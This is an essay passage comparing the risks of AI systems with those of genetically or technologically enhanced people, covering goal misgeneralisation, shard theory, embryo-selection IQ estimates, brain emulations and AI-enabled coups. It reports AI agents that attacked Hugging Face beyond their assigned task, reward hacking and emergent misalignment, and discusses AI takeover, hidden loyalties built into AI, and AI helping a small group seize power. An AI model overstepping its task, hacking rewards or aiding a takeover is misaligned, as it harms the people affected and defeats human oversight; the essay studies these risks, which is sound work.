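Some researchers have tested people and machines on the same problems, though these involved recognising objects or playing games, not making moral choices. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) used pictures in which the shape and the surface disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. People went by shape about 96 percent of the time, while a standard neural network trained on ordinary photographs did so about 22 percent of the time. Either rule works on ordinary photographs, where cat-shaped things have cat fur, but people and the network had learned to use different ones.

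Langosco and colleagues saw a similar choice in an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When they offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. A person might have gone by shape instead, but that would also have been a guess, because nothing in the training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much people rely on what they already know. People needed about 2 minutes to finish a simple platform game, but more than 20 when the researchers changed it so that players could no longer use some of their ordinary knowledge about objects. This suggests that a person would probably not make the CoinRun agent's mistake, because she already knows that coins are worth having and walls are not. If the coin looked like a grey square, and reaching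 the wall had always brought points, she might well run to the wall too.

Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, see this as part of a general difference between people and systems that learn statistically. People can learn from a few examples because evolution and experience have given them strong expectations about objects and other people, and because they look for causes. Statistical systems pick up whatever correlations their data contain and tend to fail when those correlations change. People also overgeneralise, and the paper gives stereotyping as an example.

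Their paper surveys other people's results, and the newest AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks much better than many of the systems it describes. It also deals mostly with concepts and skills. Someone who can recognise cruelty in any setting has generalised the concept perfectly, but she may still be willing to be cruel. Good human concepts would therefore help an enhanced person know when she was doing wrong, but something else would have to make her care.

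### Evolution or childhood

People disagree about how closely an AI's goals will resemble the intended ones, partly because they disagree about what to compare training with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet it produced people who want food, love and friendship, and who use contraception. They expect training to similarly produce a complicated set of strange drives that happen to earn high scores. Langosco and colleagues draw the same parallel and explain why substitute goals are common. A substitute goal can be easier to learn because it gives more frequent feedback. An animal finds out several times a day whether it has eaten well, but it may never find out how many grandchildren it had.

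Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorem, think learning within one life is a better comparison. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), they describe how a baby might come to want juice. Its genes make sweetness rewarding. When it happens to drink juice, its brain strengthens whatever led it to drink, and over time it starts to seek juice when juice is nearby. They think more complicated values develop similarly from simple rewards and a great deal of learning. Evolution supplied the rewards but never directly adjusted what an adult wanted.

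| | Evolution | Learning within a life | Training an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Connections in one brain | Numerical settings in one network |
| Source of feedback | Survival and reproduction | Innate rewards, experience and other people | Examples, scores and human ratings |
| Result | A body and a set of innate rewards | The wants, habits and scruples of one person | The behaviour of one model |

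The middle column is closer to the last one in mechanism, and most people do acquire recognisably human values. This is only partly reassuring, because people all start with much the same innate rewards, including Byrnes's approval reward if he is right about it. A similar way of learning could produce quite different values when the rewards come from an automatic scorer. People also don't simply adopt the goal that their rewards point to. Hardly anyone wants to spend life with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centres, so learned goals can also differ from the reward signal that shaped them within a single life.

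Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out another weakness in the comparison with evolution. Natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors aim at genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and harm early in training, so later training can use them. He grants that a system may understand a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks a concept learned early is more likely to shape the system's eventual goals.

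Our ancestors' kindness probably improved their genetic fitness because they lived among people who could return it or punish its absence. Many of us now tip in foreign restaurants we will never visit again. In terms of genetic fitness, this is the same sort of mistake as running past the coin, but it benefits the waiter. If a person has come to value kindness for its own sake, she may stay kind even when she no longer needs anyone's goodwill.

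A more intelligent person might be less prone to this helpful mistake. The prisoner's dilemma experiments suggest that she would probably quickly notice when honesty no longer benefited her, and might then stay honest only if she valued it for its own sake.

### Whether broad experience is enough

Thorstad thinks misgeneralisation should become less of a problem as systems grow more capable. He writes that the range of mistakes "narrows much as it does in humans" as systems encounter more varied environments. He cites no study of people to support this comparison. His evidence is that GPT-4o, when asked about the game with keys and chests, said it would be inefficient to collect keys and leave the chests closed.

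The answer is correct, but it may come partly from the model's training data, since the game had been a published example of misgeneralisation for years. Ilievski and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on later ones. Explaining the right strategy in a game also doesn't show which goal a system would pursue while playing.

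The CoinRun results suggest that Thorstad's claim needs a qualification. The agent learned to handle new obstacles because its training levels were extremely varied, but it learned nothing about whether the coin mattered because the coin was always in the same place. Training on a small number of levels with the coin elsewhere reduced misgeneralisation far more than training on many thousands of new landscapes. Experience reduces misgeneralisation when it includes situations in which the possible goals lead to different actions.

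People get many experiences of this kind. A child who finds a wallet in an empty street learns something about herself, and so do her parents if she brings it home. But almost nobody has been in a position where no one else could retaliate against them. A person could live a long and varied life without facing that situation, which would show whether she acts fairly because she loves fairness or because she fears reprisal. Strong enhancement might put her in it for the first time.

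Emergent misalignment is a harder case for Thorstad, because language models have had broader exposure to human thought than any earlier machine. They learned about scruples from their training text, which also supplied the villains that Vetter and colleagues found. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were also highly capable, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Thorstad could fairly answer that none of these systems tried to disempower humanity. His claim was about catastrophic mistakes, and what has occurred so far falls well short of that, but broad experience hasn't prevented serious mistakes.

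### How human safe motives need to be

Carlsmith argues that an AI could be safe even if its motives are strange. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an agent that pushes the whole future towards its own ideals, because value fragility would make a small flaw in those ideals disastrous. Carlsmith accepts that danger for the sake of argument and says that nobody should build such an agent. He wants systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. These would need reliable objections to certain actions, which can tolerate more error than a complete vision of a good world. Similarly, an image classifier doesn't recognize cats the way people do and can mislabel odd pictures, but it may be reliable enough for ordinary use.

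He divides the motives that matter into four:

- satisfaction, or how content the agent is with its best legitimate option
- inhibition, or how averse it is to the steps that taking power would require
- failure aversion, or how much it fears the result of a failed attempt
- ambition, or how much it wants what power would bring

The recent evidence supports part of this. The model that learned to seek reward and the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had few goals beyond their tasks, but their inhibitions failed. Carlsmith had already observed that AI systems that misbehave mostly pursue goals that people can understand, such as finishing the task. That remained true in 2026, but the familiarity of the agents' goal did little to protect Hugging Face.

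He also concedes that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and that an agent whose scruples rule out one route to a goal may find another that those scruples don't cover. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such scruples in machines smarter than people. His claim is therefore limited mainly to systems of intermediate ability.

The same distinction is useful for enhanced people. For her neighbours to be safe, an enhanced woman must be unwilling to deceive or coerce them, including in ways that no existing rule forbids, but she needn't share their religion or politics. Human motives don't guarantee such unwillingness, but her neighbours would have one advantage over the makers of an AI, because they share many of her feelings and have long experience of how such feelings can go wrong.

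### What enhanced people would keep

An enhanced person would learn her goals in conditions that no present AI shares. Several of these could affect how she acts in new situations, and some kinds of enhancement would preserve them better than others.

| Difference from AI | How it could shape her goals | What might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Innate social rewards | Other people's feelings affect her before anyone explains why they should | Changes to the genes or brain circuits involved, or a poor emulation |
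| A body | She depends on others as a child, and food, rest and company can satisfy many of her wants | Emulation |
| Slow development | Adults have years to notice a bad tendency while she is too weak to do much harm | A sudden gain in adulthood, or an emulation that runs much faster than a brain |
| Correction by peers | She finds out how others respond when she is unfair | Any gain large enough that her peers can't follow what she is doing |

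Innate social rewards probably matter most for what a child comes to want, since without them the same upbringing might teach her only how to appear kind. Strong enhancement is most likely to remove a different condition, correction by peers. A child born from an embryo selected for high intelligence would still have a body, parents and ordinary feelings, but by the age of ten she might be able to fool most of the adults she knew.

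Sudden changes in adulthood needn't alter what people want. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) studied Swedish lottery winners and found that their yearly earnings fell by only about 1 percent of the prize, or about 10,000 kronor a year for someone who won a million. Most winners evidently kept much of their working lives as they were. But lottery winners still answer to the police, their employers and their friends, and money doesn't make them better at deceiving those people.

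The timing of enhancement also affects when a person first discovers that being honest and avoiding punishment can lead to different choices. A child who has always been cleverer than her playmates learns this early. If she chooses badly, it will be over sweets or homework, and adults have some chance of finding out and years in which to respond. A person who gains the same ability at forty has firmer habits, but she may not face that choice until she has a career, money and influence, and the people around her have stopped checking.

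## Whether enhanced people and AI systems pose different risks

Even if people and AI systems seek power for the same reasons, they may not be equally dangerous, because they differ in what they can do and in who can stop them. Joseph Stalin, for example, needed a vast number of policemen, clerks and informers to rule the Soviet Union. He also had to sleep, and he died at 74. Raising his IQ by 40 points would have changed none of this. An AI system with his ambitions might run thousands of copies of itself, work all night and operate indefinitely.

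The table compares five kinds of agent, assuming that each technology works (most don't yet) and that the AI is capable enough to attempt a takeover.

| | People enhanced before birth | People with brain implants | Brain emulations | Unenhanced people commanding AI | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of improvement | One generation at a time | Years between devices | Perhaps days, through faster computers and edits | As fast as their AI improves | Months between versions, perhaps less |
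| Copying | Impossible | Possible for the device, not the person | Cheap, and copies share memories and goals | Possible for the AI, not the person | Cheap |
| Reliance on others' cooperation | High | High, including on whoever maintains the device | Low once copies can do most jobs | Falls as AI replaces staff and soldiers | Low once it can maintain its own computers |
| Lifespan | Human | Human | No fixed limit | Human, though their AI could outlast them | No fixed limit |
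| Ease of detection | Easy to find the person, hard to know her plans | Much the same | Hard to count copies, but possible to inspect the software | Hard if preparations look like ordinary work | Hard to trace copies, but possible to monitor some of its reasoning |
| Likely motive for harm | Ambition, rivalry or misguided idealism | The same, or tampering through the device | Human motives, perhaps altered by editing | Ambition, revenge or cruelty | A goal learned in training, with control as a means |

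Whether someone can seize power depends mostly on how much they rely on other people. Members of a forager band can unite against a bully, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A minister with an IQ of 160 might be better at persuading the soldiers, but she would still have to persuade them, and anyone she approached could report her.

### What embryo selection can do now

Embryo selection is the only method in the table's first column that companies already sell. A laboratory reads the DNA of several embryos from one couple and gives each a polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, without changing its genes.

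The company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen with such scores in 2021, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports an estimate of hundreds of such children worldwide by 2025, mostly with parents in Silicon Valley. It puts the price of a full cycle at $50,000 to $200,000. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* describes a woman who paid about $10,000 to have her embryos screened. Many of these parents wanted to avoid disease, but some companies now also predict IQ, including Herasight, which Stein (2026) mentions in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*.

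Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, worked out how many IQ points parents could expect to gain by choosing the top-scoring embryo instead of an average one. Their model implies this formula:

Expected gain = 15 × r × m(n) / √2

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The term m(n) is how many standard deviations above average the best of n random draws from a bell curve typically falls, which is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. Dividing by √2 accounts for siblings' scores varying less than strangers' do.

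The score that Karavani and colleagues used explained 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ, so its correlation with IQ (r) was about 0.21. With ten embryos, the formula gives a gain of 3.4 points, and their simulations using real people's DNA gave about 3. With five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle, they estimated a gain of about 2.5 points.

The same formula can be used to compare later and more optimistic claims.

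| Assumption about the score | Variation in IQ explained | Gain from five embryos | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score available in 2019 | 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| A critic's ceiling for scores based on common variants | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus Genomics' claim in 2026 | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| An older, more optimistic ceiling | 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| A perfect score, if genes explain 80% of the variation | 80% | 11.0 | 14.6 |

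Nucleus advertises a difference of 14 points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, and that the company's own figure for the gap between the best and the average is about 7. The smaller figure is the relevant one because few parents would otherwise have picked the worst embryo.

Even 7 may be too high. The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* takes its 14 percent ceiling from a large study of siblings, and points out that 6 IQ points is less than the average difference between a person's scores on two tests taken a month apart. The 33 percent in *Embryo selection* came from earlier studies of the whole population, in which a genetic score can reflect family circumstances as well as the child's own genes. Nucleus avoided that problem by testing its score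 on siblings, but it adjusted the result upwards because short intelligence tests are unreliable. That adjustment may explain why its claim exceeds the 14 percent ceiling.

The US advertising industry's watchdog recommended in September 2026 that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. Freedom Bunker also reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's committees advised in December 2025 against any clinical use of polygenic screening. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which studied scores for breast cancer risk, likewise advises against routine use, partly because nobody has fully tested such scores in embryos. The oldest children chosen this way are only about six, so there are no adults to check the predictions against.

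An average gain is also a poor predictor of one child's IQ. Karavani and colleagues give an example with average parents, ten embryos and a score that explains 15 percent of the variation in IQ. The child born from the chosen embryo would have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95 percent range from 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of scoring below the population average.

### How far this is from strong enhancement

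The bottom row of the table shows that choosing among ten embryos couldn't produce strong enhancement, a gain of 30 to 50 points, even with a perfect score. With the score Nucleus claims to have, parents would need more than ten billion embryos to expect a gain of 30 points. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) reports that many couples get only two or three viable embryos per cycle. The same score would give them a gain of 2.6 or 3.9 points.

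The effect on a whole population would be smaller still. Exame reports that IVF accounted for 2.8 percent of American births in 2024, and that some countries, including Britain, ban selection for cognitive traits. If every American IVF baby born that year had had the highest Nucleus score of five embryos, the average IQ of all American children born that year would have been about 0.15 points higher.

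Small shifts in a group's average matter more at the extremes. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average were 7 points higher, with the same spread, about 1 in 180 would. But the extra people would be as clever as people who already exist, and societies have some experience living with such people.

Larger gains would need methods that don't yet work in people. Lab-grown eggs could supply many more embryos, but City News Service describes them as early-stage research. Even choosing among a thousand embryos with Nucleus's score would raise the expected gain only to about 15 points. Breeding several generations of embryos in a laboratory could in theory produce much larger gains. Gene editing could introduce useful variants that neither parent has, but thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, so a large gain would require safely editing many of them. In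 SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

Brain implants have the advantage that they could work in adults. So far, surgeons have put them mainly into people with paralysis or other medical conditions. Some of these implants restore abilities most people already have, such as moving a cursor or producing speech. No implant has been shown to raise a healthy person's general intelligence by anything close to 30 points, and a phone is currently a better aid for remembering more or calculating faster.

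### Two decades to grow up

A child born from an embryo chosen in 2026 will turn 20 in about 2047. Genomic Prediction announced its first baby a year before the release of ChatGPT, and that child is now primary school age. Over the same period, AI advanced from systems that wrote short passages of text and code to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human enhancement can't keep up with AI. On their site, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they write that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. They doubt that even adults enhanced with the help of AI could design a safe superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race, so they want frontier AI development halted first.

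Enhanced people would take decades to grow up, which makes them less useful in an emergency but also less dangerous. Teachers, doctors and neighbours would know the first cohort for twenty years before its members held important jobs. If parents selected again in each generation, and each generation added another 7 points, three generations would gain about 21 points, and the third would reach adulthood in roughly 75 years. A government could change the rules several times in that period if it disliked the results. AI developers, by contrast, release new models within months, often before anyone has finished studying the old ones.

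### Emulations as the hard case

A whole brain emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would live through twenty years in about a week. Someone could copy, pause or alter it. It would therefore combine the human motives that make enhanced people seem reassuring with most of the abilities that make AI seem dangerous.

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. In 2024, researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring map leaves out much of what determines how each neuron behaves. A 2008 roadmap suggested that human emulations might be feasible by the middle of this century.

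Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asks how competition would affect such minds. He notes that people work much better when they are rested and interested. An employer could therefore save an emulation in its best state, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Employers could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best performer and delete the rest.

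Copies who feared deletion would resist this, so the most productive workers would be those who didn't mind. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He thinks some people already have beliefs that would let them accept deletion. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard deletion and replacement by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. A devoted soldier might accept deletion even if she thought it was death.

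Competition would then favour such emulations. If anyone can make another worker for the price of running a computer, wages will fall towards that price, and a group that is even modestly more productive will be able to outbid the rest for computing time. Emulations who insisted on staying alive could no longer afford the computing time they needed. A country could forbid these practices, but Shulman expects economies of emulations to grow so fast that a rival country that allowed them might soon dominate it.

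This argument, like Alchian's about firms, relies on selection. The groups that happen to have the right attitudes toward self-sacrifice end up with most of the computers, even if no emulation wants power for its own sake or sees that self-sacrifice would help its group grow.

Emulations could also keep their goals fixed much more easily than people can, which is one of Bostrom's convergent means. In a superorganism, each copy would work for a short time and then be replaced by a fresh copy from the same saved state, before experience could change its loyalties. Shulman points out that a ruler could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force this way, with perhaps one copy watching each resident. Stalin, who repeatedly purged his own security chiefs, could have staffed the secret police with copies of himself if he had been an emulation.

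Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. For ordinary people that would be a catastrophe even if they won, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies once it had built new computers.

Shulman sees possible benefits in the same abilities. Loyal copies could enforce a liberal constitution as well as a tyranny. Two governments that distrusted each other could send joint teams of copies to inspect dangerous research, then restore the inspectors to their earlier state so that they carried no secrets home. Such agreements might prevent a race in which emulations alter themselves to work harder until little that anyone values is left. He suggests choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, since their characters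 could shape what follows.

He calls the paper a very brief sketch, and its argument depends on strong competition and weak regulation. It also assumes that a person's attitude to being deleted would stay the same when their copies were deleted thousands of times a day, or at least that it would stay the same in whichever copy the employer saved. But the argument shows why starting with human motives would offer limited protection. Editing could change those motives, and competition could favour the people whose motives were least typical.

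In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the danger depends largely on timing and computer security. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggest, less confidently, that it might also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners of computing power can protect it from theft, and open research would then make it safer. But if computing power is easy to steal, emulation could destabilise world politics, and open research might increase the danger.

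They tentatively favour the more hopeful view of security. The attack on Hugging Face is slight evidence against it. The advice to hurry is also weaker now, because processors have kept getting faster while emulation has remained distant. Anna Salamon, who worked on the subject with Shulman, argued in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that emulation is not a stable place for the world to stop, though it might help people to build safe AI.

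### Ordinary people who command AI

An unenhanced person could gain many of an emulation's advantages by controlling AI systems. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought discussed this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, when he and his colleagues published a paper on AI-enabled coups in 2025. The paper starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed others to help, or at least not to interfere. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group may no longer need that help.

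Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. The leader of a country or company could replace staff with AI that is loyal to that leader personally. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into AI systems that others, including armies, then buy and trust. Or a few people inside an AI company could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and break into computers. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against AI helping with coups, checks for hidden loyalties and shared access to the most capable systems.

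An enhanced minister planning a coup would still depend on human officers with consciences and families, while someone with a police force of obedient machines would not. Ridicule and desertion, which can restrain a would-be chief in a forager band, would have no effect on the machines. One person could also have both advantages. Children selected as embryos today will grow up with far more capable AI, and controlling it will probably add more to their power than a few extra IQ points would.

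### Whose takeover would be worse

How likely a takeover is and how bad it would be are separate questions. Davidson (2025) addresses the second in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he describes as a rough note. He compares an AI that takes over the world with a person who uses AI to do so, and leans towards thinking the AI would do less damage.

Davidson expects AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person does, because of how each acquires its values. Evolution often rewarded people's ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from both when they can avoid being caught. Developers can watch an AI far more closely and reward it for being honest and kind.

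But people who would take over the world are not typical, so the comparison should be between the people and the AI systems that would actually do it. This can reverse the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we score values on a scale where higher is better and people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, but their standard deviation is 3 because we are less sure what they will be like. Any person or AI system that scores below −2 will seize power if possible. That would include about 2 percent of people, with an average score of −2.4, and about 16 percent of AI systems, with an average of −3.6. AI systems would have better values on average, but a larger share of them would take over if they could, and those would have worse values than the people who would.

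Davidson used a graph to make this point and then partly withdrew it. He thinks whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on its respect for law and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on its long-term aims. An AI could lack that respect and still care about human welfare. If the two traits were entirely unrelated, the AI systems that took over would still average 1 in the example, and the people who took over would still average 0.

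The disagreement therefore depends on how often a willingness to seize power comes with bad values in general. The link seems strong in people. Davidson expects those who take over to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a manipulative disposition). He particularly fears sadism and revenge, which he thinks are much less likely in AI. The evidence about AI is mixed. Emergent misalignment suggests that bad traits can appear together, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ignored a clear boundary without showing malice.

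Davidson also notes that dictators do some of their worst deeds to stay in power, and might behave better once nobody could threaten them. A ruler who imprisons opponents out of fear would then have reason to stop, but one who enjoys it would not. The same test, whether the behaviour stops once its purpose is met, applies to people who hoard money. He also argues that an AI able to take over would be too competent to make certain disastrous mistakes, although he concedes that a human ruler could take an AI's advice.

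Davidson based his optimism about AI values on the models of early 2025, and he warned that it might not last. He expected developers to train later systems mostly on automatically scored tasks, which reward success more than kindness. Such systems might create a future that is efficient but almost worthless. Cases of reward hacking since then suggest that his warning was well founded.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in extinction. Hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, but a machine that had learned the wrong goal might kill people because they were in the way. Another commenter replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed allies and subjects, but a ruler who could replace them with machines might kill almost everyone else, and might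 find AI companions more entertaining than people.

The first commenter replied that most of what people want beyond food and comfort involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. Even a terrible dictatorship, unlike extinction, would leave survivors who might one day recover. This reply is strong if the dictator is mortal and needs human successors, but weaker if he becomes an emulation or leaves behind machines that will enforce his wishes forever. Some readers also pointed out that a cruel enough ruler could make life worse than extinction.

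Even if Davidson is right about human takeovers, AI could still be the larger risk. If an AI takeover were half as bad as a human one but five times as likely, its expected harm would be two and a half times as great. His note includes no estimate of how likely either is. A takeover by enhanced people who don't control AI is much less likely than either, because they would need so much help, but if they succeeded, their cruelty or kindness would matter as much as anyone's.

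### Nielsen on power itself

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen says he thinks this debate puts too much weight on who is in charge. He worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. He suspects that one exists, though he doesn't claim to know, and a superintelligence might find it centuries before people would have. A rebellious machine could use the technology, but an obedient one could just as easily reveal it to a fanatic.

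Nielsen applies the same reasoning to implants and genetic engineering, which some people hope would help humanity keep up with AI. He thinks they would probably increase the danger, because a deeper understanding of nature gives people more ways to destroy as well as to heal, whether that understanding is in a brain or a computer. He adds that a company or regulator in charge of brain implants might be able to reshape what people think.

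Nielsen's main example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some trained scientists. Its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse, and the cult carried out several attacks with chemical and biological weapons. These killed dozens of people and harmed thousands, and might have killed many more with better technique. The cult's members had ordinary human brains, and on Nielsen's account they mainly lacked competence.

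Nielsen also criticises work on making AI obey. If this work succeeds, it removes the danger of AI acting against its owners, but it also makes AI more profitable and so speeds up its development. It could also make the coups Davidson describes easier, since anyone who wants to rule through AI needs it to follow orders.

The argument is right that a discovery can be dangerous whatever its discoverer wanted, but it is less persuasive as a reason to treat all intelligence alike. Nielsen stresses that institutions usually cope with new dangers if they have time, but that a sudden jump in ability could leave them behind. Embryo selection offers perhaps 7 IQ points to a small number of children who will need twenty years to use them, whereas an expert AI adviser could be available to thousands of groups like Aum Shinrikyo at once.
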